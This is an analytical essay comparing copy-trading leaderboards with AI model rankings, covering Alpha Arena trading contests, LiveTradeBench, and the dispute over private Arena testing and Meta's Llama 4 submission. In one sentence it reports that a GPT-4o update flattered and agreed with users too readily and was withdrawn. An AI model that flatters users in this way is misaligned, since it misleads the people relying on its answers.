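Bybit ranks its leaders and also gives them official levels, from Cadet at the bottom to Gold at the top. Leaders move up by depositing money and making consistent profits. In 2023, a Cadet could have up to 100 followers and took 10% of their profits, while a Gold leader could have up to 2,000 and took 15%.

Kawai and colleagues tracked followers' results after leaders were promoted to Gold. Followers of the median Gold portfolio were in profit for about a week, but their results then fell sharply and became negative. In the worst quarter of portfolios, followers' losses exceeded $15,000 within ten days of the promotion.

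Those 15,000 dollars appear to be the combined losses of everyone copying a portfolio. If 2,000 people shared the loss equally, each lost 7.50 dollars. If 100 did, each lost 150 dollars, or about 30% of the 500 dollars that a Bybit follower typically committed. The combined figure therefore doesn't show whether individual losses were minor or severe. Some of these losses may also have existed only on paper, because the leaders had not yet closed the positions.

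The good first week is also doubtful, because the researchers used Bybit's seven-day profit figure. A day after a promotion, that figure still includes six days from before the promotion. Someone who began copying on the day of the promotion did not receive those earlier profits. The apparent collapse after a week may be partly due to those profits dropping out of the figure.

Some decline was likely anyway, because Bybit promotes leaders after a run of profits, when their recent luck has probably been better than usual. Promotion also lets many more people copy them, so the same percentage loss can produce a much larger loss in dollars. Followers paid more for a leader with the Gold badge, but the result shows that the badge was a poor guide to the next ten days. It doesn't prove that leaders trade worse after reaching Gold.

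### A hedge fund and its less risky copy

In an unusual case in July 2026, followers lost much less than the person they were copying. Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, which invests in companies that stand to benefit from AI, lost 67% that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *5,000 investors still copy the AI trader who blew up*). Its lenders demanded more security for their loans, and the fund had to sell most of its publicly traded holdings to Citadel, a larger investment firm, at a 10% discount.

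People could copy the fund through Autopilot, an app that builds portfolios from the published holdings of well-known investors and politicians. Autopilot's version of the fund fell by about 30% in July. Autopilot does not borrow, bet on falling prices or trade derivatives, so its followers copied only the fund's shares.

Borrowing magnifies such a loss. A fund that holds two dollars of shares for every dollar of its own money loses 60% when the shares fall by 30%, even before any forced sales. It then needs a 150% gain to recover, while someone who lost 30% without borrowing needs about 43%. In a good month, the same borrowing would have made the fund rise much faster than the copy. Autopilot's followers were therefore buying a safer strategy than the one that had produced the fund's record.

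Their information was also old. Autopilot updates its portfolio from quarterly filings, which American investment managers can submit up to 45 days after the quarter ends. If a fund sells a stock on the first day of a quarter, its followers may not find out for four and a half months. Such a delay is normally a disadvantage, but it may have helped here because the shares rallied after the fund sold them to Citadel.

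Investors had put about $32 million into the Autopilot strategy since its launch in March. They withdrew between $3 million and $5 million after the fund's troubles became public, while more than 5,000 people kept about $28 million invested. By early August the strategy was up 53.4% since March, but that is a time-weighted return. People who joined shortly before the July fall did much worse, so the average dollar may have earned far less.

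### Which parts of the gap exist for AI

Most of the gap between what followers and their advisor earn shrinks or disappears when the advisor is an AI model. Luck has only a small effect on a score based on tens of thousands of votes, and developers don't take a share of users' profits. Adding users doesn't normally make a model's answers worse, because the company can run more copies of the model. If it runs short of computers, users are more likely to face delays, usage limits or higher prices than worse advice. The number of users could still matter when they compete with one another, because a trading idea loses value once everyone has it.

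Joining late also does less harm with AI models than in copy trading. Someone who adopts a good model six months late misses six months of better help, but from then on gets the same model as early adopters.

A closer parallel to inexact copying can arise when several companies host the same open model. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics exam through different hosts. Several hosts' versions scored about 93%, while the version on Microsoft's Azure service scored 80%. Microsoft traced the problem to outdated software that ignored the setting for how much reasoning the model should do. An Azure customer who had chosen the model for its published score would have received a weaker version of it.

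Switching between models also takes time, because users may have to rewrite instructions, reconnect software and learn where the new model makes mistakes. Suppose each switch takes ten hours, and a new model takes over first place every 13 weeks. A user who skips one model and moves straight to the next saves ten hours, but loses 13 weeks of whatever time the skipped model would have saved. Switching every time is therefore worthwhile only if each new model saves at least

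10 / 13 ≈ 0.77 hours per week

compared with the one before. If it saves half an hour a week, the user loses 6.5 hours by skipping a model but avoids ten hours of work. A large company with many systems to test might need a much bigger improvement. These numbers are invented, and no published study appears to have measured the cost of switching for ordinary users.

Price changes mostly favour users who are willing to switch models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. Someone who stays with an old model at its original price can pay many times more than necessary for the same quality. They are like an investor who never leaves an expensive fund, except that they can test a cheaper model before switching.

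### Models that change after people adopt them

Just as a leader can change strategy after attracting followers, a developer can change a model without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the prime-number task over the same period.

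The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not necessarily a loss of ability. The June version of GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped even otherwise correct code from running in the test. A person could delete the marks, but the change could suddenly break a company's software if it ran the answers automatically.

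Some changes are plainly mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered and agreed with users too readily. That August and September, three technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, one of the faults sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server in the worst hour. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline users reported, so a public benchmark could easily have missed it too.

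Developers also withdraw models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu, then restored it for paying users within days, after many complained. Advisors disappear much faster in copy trading, where the median portfolio on TraderWagon lasted 2.9 days, according to Kawai and colleagues.

Changes after adoption can also help users, who may get a better model without paying more or having to choose it. But it is hard to know whether a change has made the model better or worse. Programmers who build on a model can often select a dated version that should stay the same until the company retires it. People who use a chat app usually can't, and those who have stopped checking its answers may be the last to notice if it gets worse.

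## What happened when AI models were ranked and copied with real money

In October 2025, the AI company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a contest called Alpha Arena. A live public leaderboard showed their balances, and other people could copy the trades. Within ten days, two of the models had more than doubled their money, but a week later they had lost most of the gain. Alpha Arena is the closest thing in AI to a copy-trading platform, although its records cover only the models' accounts and not those of the people who copied them.

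### Alpha Arena's first season

The contestants were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. They traded from 18 October to 3 November. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, all six received the same instructions and price data, but no news. Every two or three minutes, software sent each model the latest figures, and the model replied with a decision to buy, bet on a fall, hold or close a position.

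The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and let people bet far more than they own. The limit was 20 times the money committed to a trade, according to 新浪网's review of the contest, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

One trade in Nof1's logs shows how quickly this could move a model up the leaderboard. On 19 October Claude had 10,259 dollars and bet about 67,000 dollars on bitcoin. Bitcoin rose by 2.6% over the next 16 hours, which earned Claude 1,756 dollars, or 17% of its account. By then its bets on three coins added up to 7.4 times its balance, so a 1% fall in all three would have cost it 7.4% of that balance.

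*nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions*, published by blocmates during the season, reported that people could copy the models through services such as Coinpilot. Social media posts about Nof1's experiments drew more than 50 million views in total, according to 新浪网.

### What a follower would have kept

The leading model changed repeatedly. Claude was up 23% early on 20 October, according to Nof1's log. The same day, Finbold's *Which AI trades crypto best* (2025) listed DeepSeek and Grok as the top two, with gains of more than 14%, while Gemini had already lost 43%.

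A week later, DeepSeek had $22,900 and Qwen had $20,850, according to cryptonewz's *China’s DeepSeek and Alibaba’s Qwen AI Beat Rivals in Crypto Trading Contest*. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* (2025) puts DeepSeek at $22,031 that day, but balances moved fast enough for both figures to be right. By 31 October, DeepSeek's gain had shrunk to 46%, though it still led, and GPT-5 was down 75% (Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, 2025).

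Qwen won. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, posted final balances of 12,231 dollars for Qwen, 10,489 for DeepSeek, 5,799 for Claude, 5,445 for Gemini, 4,208 for Grok and 4,126 for GPT-5, as ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reported. The returns in 新浪网's review match these for the two models that made money but not for the four that lost it. They work out to about 6,900 dollars for Claude and 3,700 for GPT-5, with Grok ahead of Gemini. On either set of figures, splitting money equally between all six models at the start would have led to a loss of 28% to 30%.

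The table shows what people who joined later would have gained or lost by the end of the season if they had copied every position exactly and at no extra cost.

| Model copied | Joined | Model's balance then | Result using Azhang's balances | Result using 新浪网's returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20 October | $12,296 | −53% | −44% |
| DeepSeek, in first place | 27 October | $22,900 | −54% | −54% |
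| Qwen, in second place | 27 October | $20,850 | −41% | −41% |
| DeepSeek, in first place | 31 October | $14,600 | −28% | −28% |
| GPT-5, far behind | 31 October | $2,500 | +65% | +49% |

DeepSeek gained 4.9% over the season, but a person who began copying it when its results looked most impressive would have lost more than half their money in a week. People who invest late in ordinary funds face the same problem, but here borrowing made the losses happen within days.

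In the last days of the contest, followers who relied on the leaderboard would have made a loss and missed a profit. But the last row is no reason to copy losers, because GPT-5 had so little money left that winning back about 1,600 dollars, or 1,200 on the other figures, was a huge percentage gain.

### How much of the lead was luck

Nof1 had warned that early successes might be luck, and the rankings had changed from one run to the next in its trSials before the launch. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, tested this by simulating traders who acted at random, with the same coins and similar borrowing and trading frequency. In about 10% of cases, random trading did as well as the best model had by late October.

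A leaderboard shows the best of several contestants, which makes a lucky star much more likely. If each of six random traders had an independent 10% chance of doing that well, the chance that at least one would is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

The real figure is probably lower, because contestants who trade the same coins on the same days share some of their luck. Still, one of six traders with no skill could easily have done as well as DeepSeek.

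The winner's trading also fits the earlier warning about extreme scores. Nof1 found that Qwen consistently placed the largest bets, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's. It made only 43 trades all season, compared with Gemini's 238. A few large bets leave more to chance than many small ones, although Gemini's frequent trading ran up fees.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested trading agents on past American share prices and found that runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a model's random choices, finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A person who sets up their own DeepSeek agent because DeepSeek leads a contest may therefore get quite different trades than they would by copying the contest account.

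Longer contests would help, but they might have to be impossibly long. Suppose a model gains 0.5% on an average day, which would be an extraordinary advantage, and its daily results have an SD of 10 percentage points. Over n days, luck gives its average daily result an SD of 10/√n. For the gain to be twice as large as that, the contest would have to last

n = (2 × 10 / 0.5)² = 1,600 days

That is more than four years, but all six models in the first season had successors within about a year. Nof1 could run many copies of each model to average out their random choices, but every copy would face the same market on the same days.

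Scoring models by trading profit therefore gives up the large samples that make other AI rankings more reliable than fund rankings. Seventeen days of trading were too few to establish which of the six models was the best trader, or whether any had skill. The season is much better evidence about what can happen to followers, since the losses in the table don't depend on whether luck or skill produced the lead.

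### Later contests

That November, the cryptocurrency exchange BingX ran its own contest, AI Arena, with the same six models. Four of them had just lost between 30% and 63% in Alpha Arena. BingX gave each model 10,000 dollars to trade perpetual futures and let customers copy any of them with one click. It told customers that results would "come down to pure strategy and risk control" (BingX, 2025).

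Nof1's next contest, Season 1.5, ran for about two weeks from 20 November. Eight models traded contracts tied to American technology shares in four parallel competitions, with 10,000 dollars per model in each. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes a standard contest, one that stressed protecting capital, one that let models see their rivals' results and their own rank, and one that required heavy borrowing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led after the first day.

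Grok 4.20, a later version of a model that had lost heavily in October, did best overall. Only six of the 32 results were profits, and the combined accounts lost about a third of their value, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok's best result was a 34.6% gain in the contest that showed models their rank. It averaged 12.1% over all four contests, so its average in the other three was about 4.6%. A platform that advertised only the best result would have been reporting an accurate number, but one nearly three times Grok's average.

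HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports a different ranking. Ten newer models started with 100,000 dollars each and traded mainly currencies at live prices for six weeks from April 2026. Qwen came first with a gain of 9.9%. DeepSeek, which had placed second in Nof1's first season, came last with a loss of 15.1%.

Qwen's second win is the best hint of lasting skill in these contests, but it is weak evidence. If the order had been random, Qwen would still have won again one time in ten. The two winners were also different versions of Qwen, and a person who chose Qwen for its patience in October would have been copying a very different trader by December. In one contest between the two wins, Qwen traded 1,418 times, while Grok traded 158 times under the same instructions.

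Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, has tracked 11 such arenas. ThinkAdvisor reports that all 11 had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Every arena could therefore rank a profitable model first for people to copy, even where most models lost money.

These losses don't prove that AI can't trade well. Moran points out that the arenas give models little access to private research and execute trades less efficiently than a good hedge fund. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that anyone whose AI strategy starts working will keep quiet about it, because trading on it pays better than publicity. If so, the models the public can copy are a poor sample of what AI can do. Followers would also have reason to ask why anyone is offering them a profitable strategy.

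### Whether chat rankings predict trading results

A person without a trading record to consult might pick the model that leads a general ranking. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) provides the most direct test of that choice. From August to October 2025, 21 models managed two simulated portfolios at live prices for 50 trading days. One portfolio held 15 American stocks and cash. The other held bets on Polymarket, a site where people wager on events such as a recession or a ceasefire. The models couldn't borrow or bet on falling share prices.

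Yu and colleagues then compared the returns with the models' scores on LMArena (now Arena). The rank correlation was 0.054 for shares and −0.38 for Polymarket. Results in one market also barely predicted results in the other. GPT-4.1 earned the most on shares, 6.3%, but lost 34% on Polymarket.

The correlation of −0.38 isn't good evidence that better chat models trade worse, because with only 21 models its margin of error includes zero. The margin around 0.054 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.5. Luck also obscures any real relationship. If the reliability of a 50-day return were 0.1, even a perfect measure of trading skill would correlate at only about 0.32 with the results. The study therefore doesn't establish whether Arena scores reflect trading skill, but someone who used them to pick a model for those 50 days would have gained little or nothing.

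There was also very little difference to predict among the share portfolios. All 21 models made money, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%. The gap between the best and worst is smaller than Wang's average gap between two runs of the same model, although the two studies covered different periods and used different rules.

Yu and colleagues also checked how each model would have done if its positions had taken effect several days late. On Polymarket the delay lowered returns by about two percentage points, which they take as evidence that the models responded usefully to news. With shares, a two-day delay made almost no difference. Followers would therefore have lost little by copying share trades slowly, but the result also suggests that the models' latest decisions about shares weren't worth much.

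*When Agents Trade* (2025) tested several agent designs with several models in live cryptocurrency and share markets. An agent's design, including how it remembers past trades and handles risk, affected the results more than the choice of model. A leaderboard that lists only model names may therefore leave out much of what a user needs to know.

### What users' own accounts earned

Alpha Arena's balances show what copying could have paid. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest record of what users themselves earned. The researchers' company, DX Research Group, ran both systems it describes. Users set up their own AI agents with written instructions and sliders for risk, trade size and similar choices, so they weren't copying a leader.

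In the first system, 3,505 accounts traded their owners' money for 21 days in February and March 2026. They could trade 12 memecoins, tokens whose value rests mostly on jokes and online attention. The median account ended with 49% of its starting money, and only 16.2% of accounts made a profit.

The game itself was harsh, charging 2.3% on every trade and periodically eliminating the weakest token. An agent that moved its whole balance into a token and out again ten times would have lost 37% to fees alone. Users as a group also did much better than the median, withdrawing 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited. Some accounts must have lost far less than half, and some people may have withdrawn money before trading much of it.

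A model leaderboard could not have helped these users, because every agent ran on the same version of Qwen. The differences between accounts came from settings, timing and luck. Among the 87 owners who used only the sliders and never wrote to their agent, 41% made a profit. These owners chose not to write to their agents, so they may have differed from other owners in other ways too.

The second system began in June 2026 on Hyperliquid, the exchange that Alpha Arena had used. Most of its accounts held practice money. Over one week in August, 15% of the AI accounts were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Barton and colleagues took the human sample from a leaderboard, which probably made human traders look more successful than they were. But the AI agents' results were also overstated because the practice accounts left out some trading costs, and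 the agents would have lost money even without fees.

The agents' software also showed them leaderboards of the three coins that had risen most, the three that had fallen most, and the three most heavily traded. The agents bought the third-biggest riser 1.75 times as often as the fourth, although the two were otherwise much alike. The Wall Street Journal's list of top funds had a similar effect on human investors. The cause is simpler for the agents, because they weren't shown the fourth coin on the list of risers. Whoever sets the length of such a list therefore influences what the agents buy.

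### Results from current models

Newer models have not yet changed these results. In June 2026, Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations to three leading models, including Claude Fable 5, which later led Text Arena. On average, each model's choice was about 2.6 percentage points worse than the best available choice, and the differences between models were too small to measure. The replay cost $204 with Claude Fable 5 and $8 with Qwen3.7-plus. It tested short-term decisions, so one of the models could still earn more than the others over months.

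Claude was more consistent than the two Qwen models. When the researchers repeated a situation and required a trade, Claude changed its choice 35% of the time, while the Qwen models changed theirs 90% to 95% of the time. Consistency didn't make the choices better, but someone who follows an inconsistent model has less idea which trades they will be copying.

In *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), nine recent models wrote complete strategies for Chinese shares instead of trading day by day. The models used data from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers then tested each strategy on data from 2024. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but no model beat a portfolio that held equal amounts of every share. The models may have read about 2024 during training, but that should have helped them, so it probably doesn't explain why they fell short.

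Wang reached a similar conclusion from 91 runs with six models from four companies. Most of each return came from movements in the whole market or in the types of share the agent held. Once Wang allowed for those, no model had a statistically significant advantage, and the models' picks did no better than random shares from the same industries. The agents bought shares in companies with good news, but they earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines.

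Models do better on some narrower financial tasks. ThinkAdvisor describes a benchmark from the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, in which ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Testing many separate predictions can also rank models more reliably than tracking one trading account. But an accurate forecast makes money only if the market price doesn't already reflect it.

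### Trading agents from ordinary brokers

In September 2026 the American broker Robinhood began offering trading agents to millions of customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Customers can choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They build the agents themselves inside the app, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Agentic Trading* (2026). Some US lawmakers had already questioned the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, about the safety of such tools in July, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

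Nof1, which has a commercial interest in this market, has been more cautious. It plans to let ordinary people build trading agents too, but only after a second full season, which had not started by late November 2026. "LLMs can't really make money by themselves," Azhang told Bloomberg in the article that ThinkAdvisor republished. He thinks they need sophisticated software and data around them to have any chance.

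A Robinhood customer who builds an agent has no leader's record to chase, which removes one of the main dangers of copy trading. But the customer still has to choose a model and may use a general leaderboard to do so. Evidence from LiveTradeBench and the replayed trades suggests that those rankings would be almost useless for predicting which agent will earn more. This is an inference from other systems, because Robinhood's wider rollout is only about two months old.

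Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) notes that most people who trade individual shares already lose money or fall behind the market. An agent could still help them if it traded less often or less rashly than they do. The early eToro figures make that plausible, since copied trades did better than the ones people chose for themselves. But it isn't a safe assumption, because Barton and colleagues' agents borrowed about four times as much relative to their accounts as the human traders did.

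## How advisors climb a ranking without giving better advice

Luck alone can put a mediocre advisor in first place, but some advisors also work to raise their rank. Leaders on copy-trading platforms can gamble with their followers' money, or run several portfolios and keep only the ones that win. AI developers can test many versions of a model in private and release the one that voters like best. Some of this effort improves the advice as well as the score, but followers can rarely tell when it does.

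### Why a leader may prefer a bad bet

Leaders who earn a share of their followers' profits usually bear none of the followers' losses. Suppose a leader has $1,000 in the account, followers have committed $100,000, and the leader receives 10% of any profit the followers make. The leader can choose a steady trade that is certain to gain 5%, or a gamble that is equally likely to gain 40% or lose 50%, for an average loss of 5%.

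| | Steady trade | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's own money | +$50 | −$50 |
| Leader's commission | +$500 | +$2,000 |
| Leader's total | +$550 | +$1,950 |
| Followers, after commission | +$4,500 | −$7,000 |

The gamble pays the leader three and a half times as much as the steady trade, although it costs the followers 7,000 dollars on average. In general,

leader's expected income = own money × average return + share × followers' money × average gain

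where the average gain counts every loss as zero. A wilder bet with the same average return has a higher average gain, so it raises the commission. In this example, the leader would need more than 15,000 dollars of their own at stake before the steady trade became the better choice.

The calculation covers only one trade. A leader who loses half of everyone's money will probably also lose the followers and their future commissions. That threat deters leaders less on a platform where they can close a failed portfolio and open another, as they could on TraderWagon.

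Kawai and colleagues estimate that leaders with a portfolio on TraderWagon's first page made over half to three quarters of their total profit from followers' commissions. Their method may overstate the share for a typical leader. They divided each portfolio's total profit by the leader's own trading profit and then averaged the ratios, so a few extreme cases can raise the average a lot. If four leaders have a ratio of 1.5 and a fifth has a ratio of 10, the average is 3.2, which implies that 69% of profit comes from commissions, even though four of the five get only a third of their profit that way.

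The extreme cases came from leaders who made very little on their own money. TraderWagon's default list ranked portfolios by percentage return, so turning $1 into $2 counted as much as turning $10,000 into $20,000. A leader could reach the first page while risking almost nothing, then earn commissions on thousands of dollars of other people's money.

### Keeping the winners and closing the losers

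TraderWagon let each leader publish up to six portfolios and calculated each one's results separately. Suppose a leader puts $100 into each of two portfolios and borrows enough to bet $1,000 on bitcoin rising in the first and $1,000 on it falling in the second. If bitcoin then rises by 5%, the first portfolio gains 50% and the second loses 50%. Overall, the leader has lost a little money to trading fees, but can close the second portfolio and advertise the first. If bitcoin had fallen, the leader would have advertised the second portfolio instead.

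Followers who see a 50% gain have no reason to suspect that the leader also bet the opposite way in another portfolio. If the surviving portfolio keeps gaining for a few more days, followers pay commission on their profits. If it loses money, the leader can close it and start again.

Kawai and colleagues describe a leader whose fourth portfolio reached TraderWagon's front page in February 2023. Most of the portfolios this leader opened afterwards closed at a loss, many within days. The researchers take this as evidence that some leaders try several strategies at once and keep the successful ones. The case shows that followers can learn little about a leader from a front-page portfolio. But a leader who simply kept failing would have a similar record, so the history doesn't establish that this leader placed opposing bets on purpose.

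The platforms' rules seem to have affected how leaders behaved. More than half of TraderWagon's portfolios were active, compared with fewer than a fifth on Bybit, which limited each leader to one portfolio until April 2023. Kawai and colleagues attribute this to TraderWagon's leaders having removed unprofitable portfolios, while Bybit's left them idle.

Bybit later allowed leaders to open more accounts without showing followers which accounts belonged to the same person. Its default ranking used the total profit of a leader's followers, and leaders could also be followers, so they could raise their own rank by copying themselves. This takes more money than the trick on TraderWagon because the score is in dollars. Bybit prohibits leaders from using several portfolios to hedge in this way, but Kawai and colleagues could not tell how well it enforces the rule.

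### How ranks and followers change a trader's risks

Traders may take more risk even when a higher rank earns them nothing. In *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (2018), Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were behind took more risk when the researchers ranked them and when they competed for tournament prizes. Students who were behind took more risk only when they competed for prizes.

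*Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with 330 professionals and 864 students, tested how publicly announcing winners or losers affected risk-taking. The announcements had only a minor effect on the professionals, because those who were behind already took more risk for the sake of their self-image. If leaders react the same way, a platform could encourage gambling just by showing them their rank, even if it abolished commissions. Many leaders are amateurs, though, and may behave more like the students.

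*Social Audience Size as a Reference Point* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger experiment, in which a cryptocurrency platform tested how gaining followers affected 12,000 of its traders in the summer of 2023. Followers received instant notice of a trader's moves, and traders earned no money for having followers. For four weeks the company gave about three quarters of the traders artificial followers. Within this group, traders who had started with nine or fewer followers gained one a week, and the rest gained nine a week.

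| Average over the four weeks | No added followers | Added followers |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 15.3% | −0.8% |
| Borrowing ratio | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Positions opened | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| Share of winning positions | 47.7% | 45.9% |

Because the company chose the traders at random, the added followers are the likely cause of these differences. The gap of 16 percentage points in returns is the least certain. The median trader in the experiment lost 43% in those four weeks, while the luckiest multiplied their money more than thirtyfold, so the averages depend heavily on a few people. The gap shrank to 8.2 points when the researchers left out inactive traders and everyone who had gained or lost more than 90%. That smaller figure could also be biased, since the added followers may have affected who lost more than 90%.

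The effect was stronger among traders who had been doing well. This fits Xu and colleagues' explanation that new followers made people overconfident, since successful traders could easily believe they had earned the attention.

Taking followers away did not undo the damage. Over the next four weeks, the company removed followers from some of the traders who had gained them. These traders borrowed and traded more than those who kept theirs, and their returns were 12 points lower, or 3 points lower when inactive and extreme cases were excluded. Xu and colleagues suggest that the traders were trying to win their followers back.

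A lead trader's results may get worse after a good run because the luck ends and because gaining followers may make the trader more reckless. An AI model doesn't become overconfident when it attracts more users, so the closest parallel is how its developer responds to the ranking.

### Twenty-seven private versions

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice using data from about two million contests among 243 models. It identified 27 private models that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Meta had 43 when Arena's separate leaderboard for images was included. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the versions they abandoned.

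This resembles a leader who opens several portfolios and closes the losers, and it can raise a score even if every version is equally good. Each version's score includes some luck in the votes. If the luck follows a normal distribution, the highest of 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors too high. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so

expected overstatement = 2.0 × 6.3 ≈ 13 points

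With only 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum, it would be about 22 points. A difference of either size could move a model several places, since only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth in late November 2026.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the scores were not substantially different because their margins of error overlapped. With margins of about 20 points, two identical models would typically finish 12 points apart, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still gain four places.

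Arena estimated that privately testing 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage from luck would disappear as new votes arrived. The same arithmetic gives about 14 points, so Arena's estimate is plausible.

Singh and colleagues' own simulation produced larger gains, but those figures are unreliable. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while their main text gives about 50 points from 20. Both can be true only if the standard deviation of the versions' scores is about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. The simulated gain depends almost entirely on this assumed spread, as Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*.

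### When the versions really differ

The technical note also separates luck in the votes from real variation between versions, which the simulation had combined. A developer who picks a version that voters truly prefer has found a better model by Arena's standard, and Arena argues that helping developers do this is part of what a benchmark is for.

Suppose the 27 versions differ in true appeal to voters with an SD of 15 points, and luck adds an SD of 6.3. The observed scores then have an SD of

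√(15² + 6.3²) ≈ 16.3

and the best of them should be about 33 points above the average version. Reliability is 0.85, so about 28 of those points are real and only 5 are luck. Fresh votes would remove the 5 and leave the 28.

The 15-point spread is invented, but real versions can differ by more than luck would explain. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. If voters liked both equally, a 38-point gap would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, given the margins of error. Nine other models scored between the two versions.

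Whether users benefit from those 28 points depends on why voters preferred the winning version. Most users gain if it reasons better, but if it is only chattier, people who want a correct answer gain nothing and may prefer a version the developer abandoned.

In its first response to criticism, Chatbot Arena said that it published a score only for the model a developer released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complained that this missed the problem, because developers could still test dozens of versions and release whichever scored highest, which encourages them to build models that appeal to Arena's voters.

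Private testing may also explain some rapid changes in first place. In November 2024, Google took the top rank on the 14th, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google regained it on the 21st with another experimental model. Singh and colleagues argue that no company could develop a new model that quickly, so Google must have been testing several at once. That is likely, but the timing doesn't show that Google chose the model for its score. It may have had another finished model ready.

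### The Llama 4 that people could not download

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they didn't find Maverick better than models ranked below it. Meta had released a different version from the one it submitted to Arena. The main clue was the ranked model's full name, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

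Arena said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the downloadable version, and promised to change its rules.

The first problem was that Meta tuned a model to please voters, although this can be a legitimate way to make a chatbot that people enjoy using. The second was that it released a different model, so people who chose Maverick for its rank did not even get the qualities that had earned the votes. In copy trading, this would be like advertising one portfolio's record and copying the trades of another. More votes would not have fixed the second problem, because they would only have produced a more accurate rating of the model that Meta didn't release.

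### What the critics and Arena each established

Singh and colleagues had an interest in the dispute. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models competed on Arena, and they disclosed that Cohere's experience there had prompted the study. Arena had an interest too, because it depends on the developers it ranks for models and revenue.

Some of Arena's disagreements with Singh and colleagues were about definitions. Arena objected that they had credited open models with only 8.8% of the activity, and said the true share was 40.9%. But the 8.8% covered only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues gave another 29.7% to open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose developers keep some of the materials private. Together the two groups had 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

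They also disagreed about whether private testing was secret. Arena pointed to the policy on unreleased models it had published in March 2024, and said any developer could submit as many versions as Arena had room for. It said large companies tested more because they built more models. But Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing one did not make this clear. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories during their study.

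Singh and colleagues established that private testing was extensive and very uneven, and that developers could hide their weaker results. Arena showed that luck in the votes gives only a modest and temporary advantage. Neither measured how much Meta or any other developer gained by choosing among versions that really differed, and that gain could be larger and last longer than the one from luck.

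Arena has since closed the loophole in the Llama 4 case. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, which removes most of the effect of luck.

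The new rules still let developers test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test ends. Only 20% of contests must be between two public models, so unreleased models could appear in as many as 80%. So a developer can still search for the version that voters like best, as long as it releases that version.

### Learning from the voters' questions

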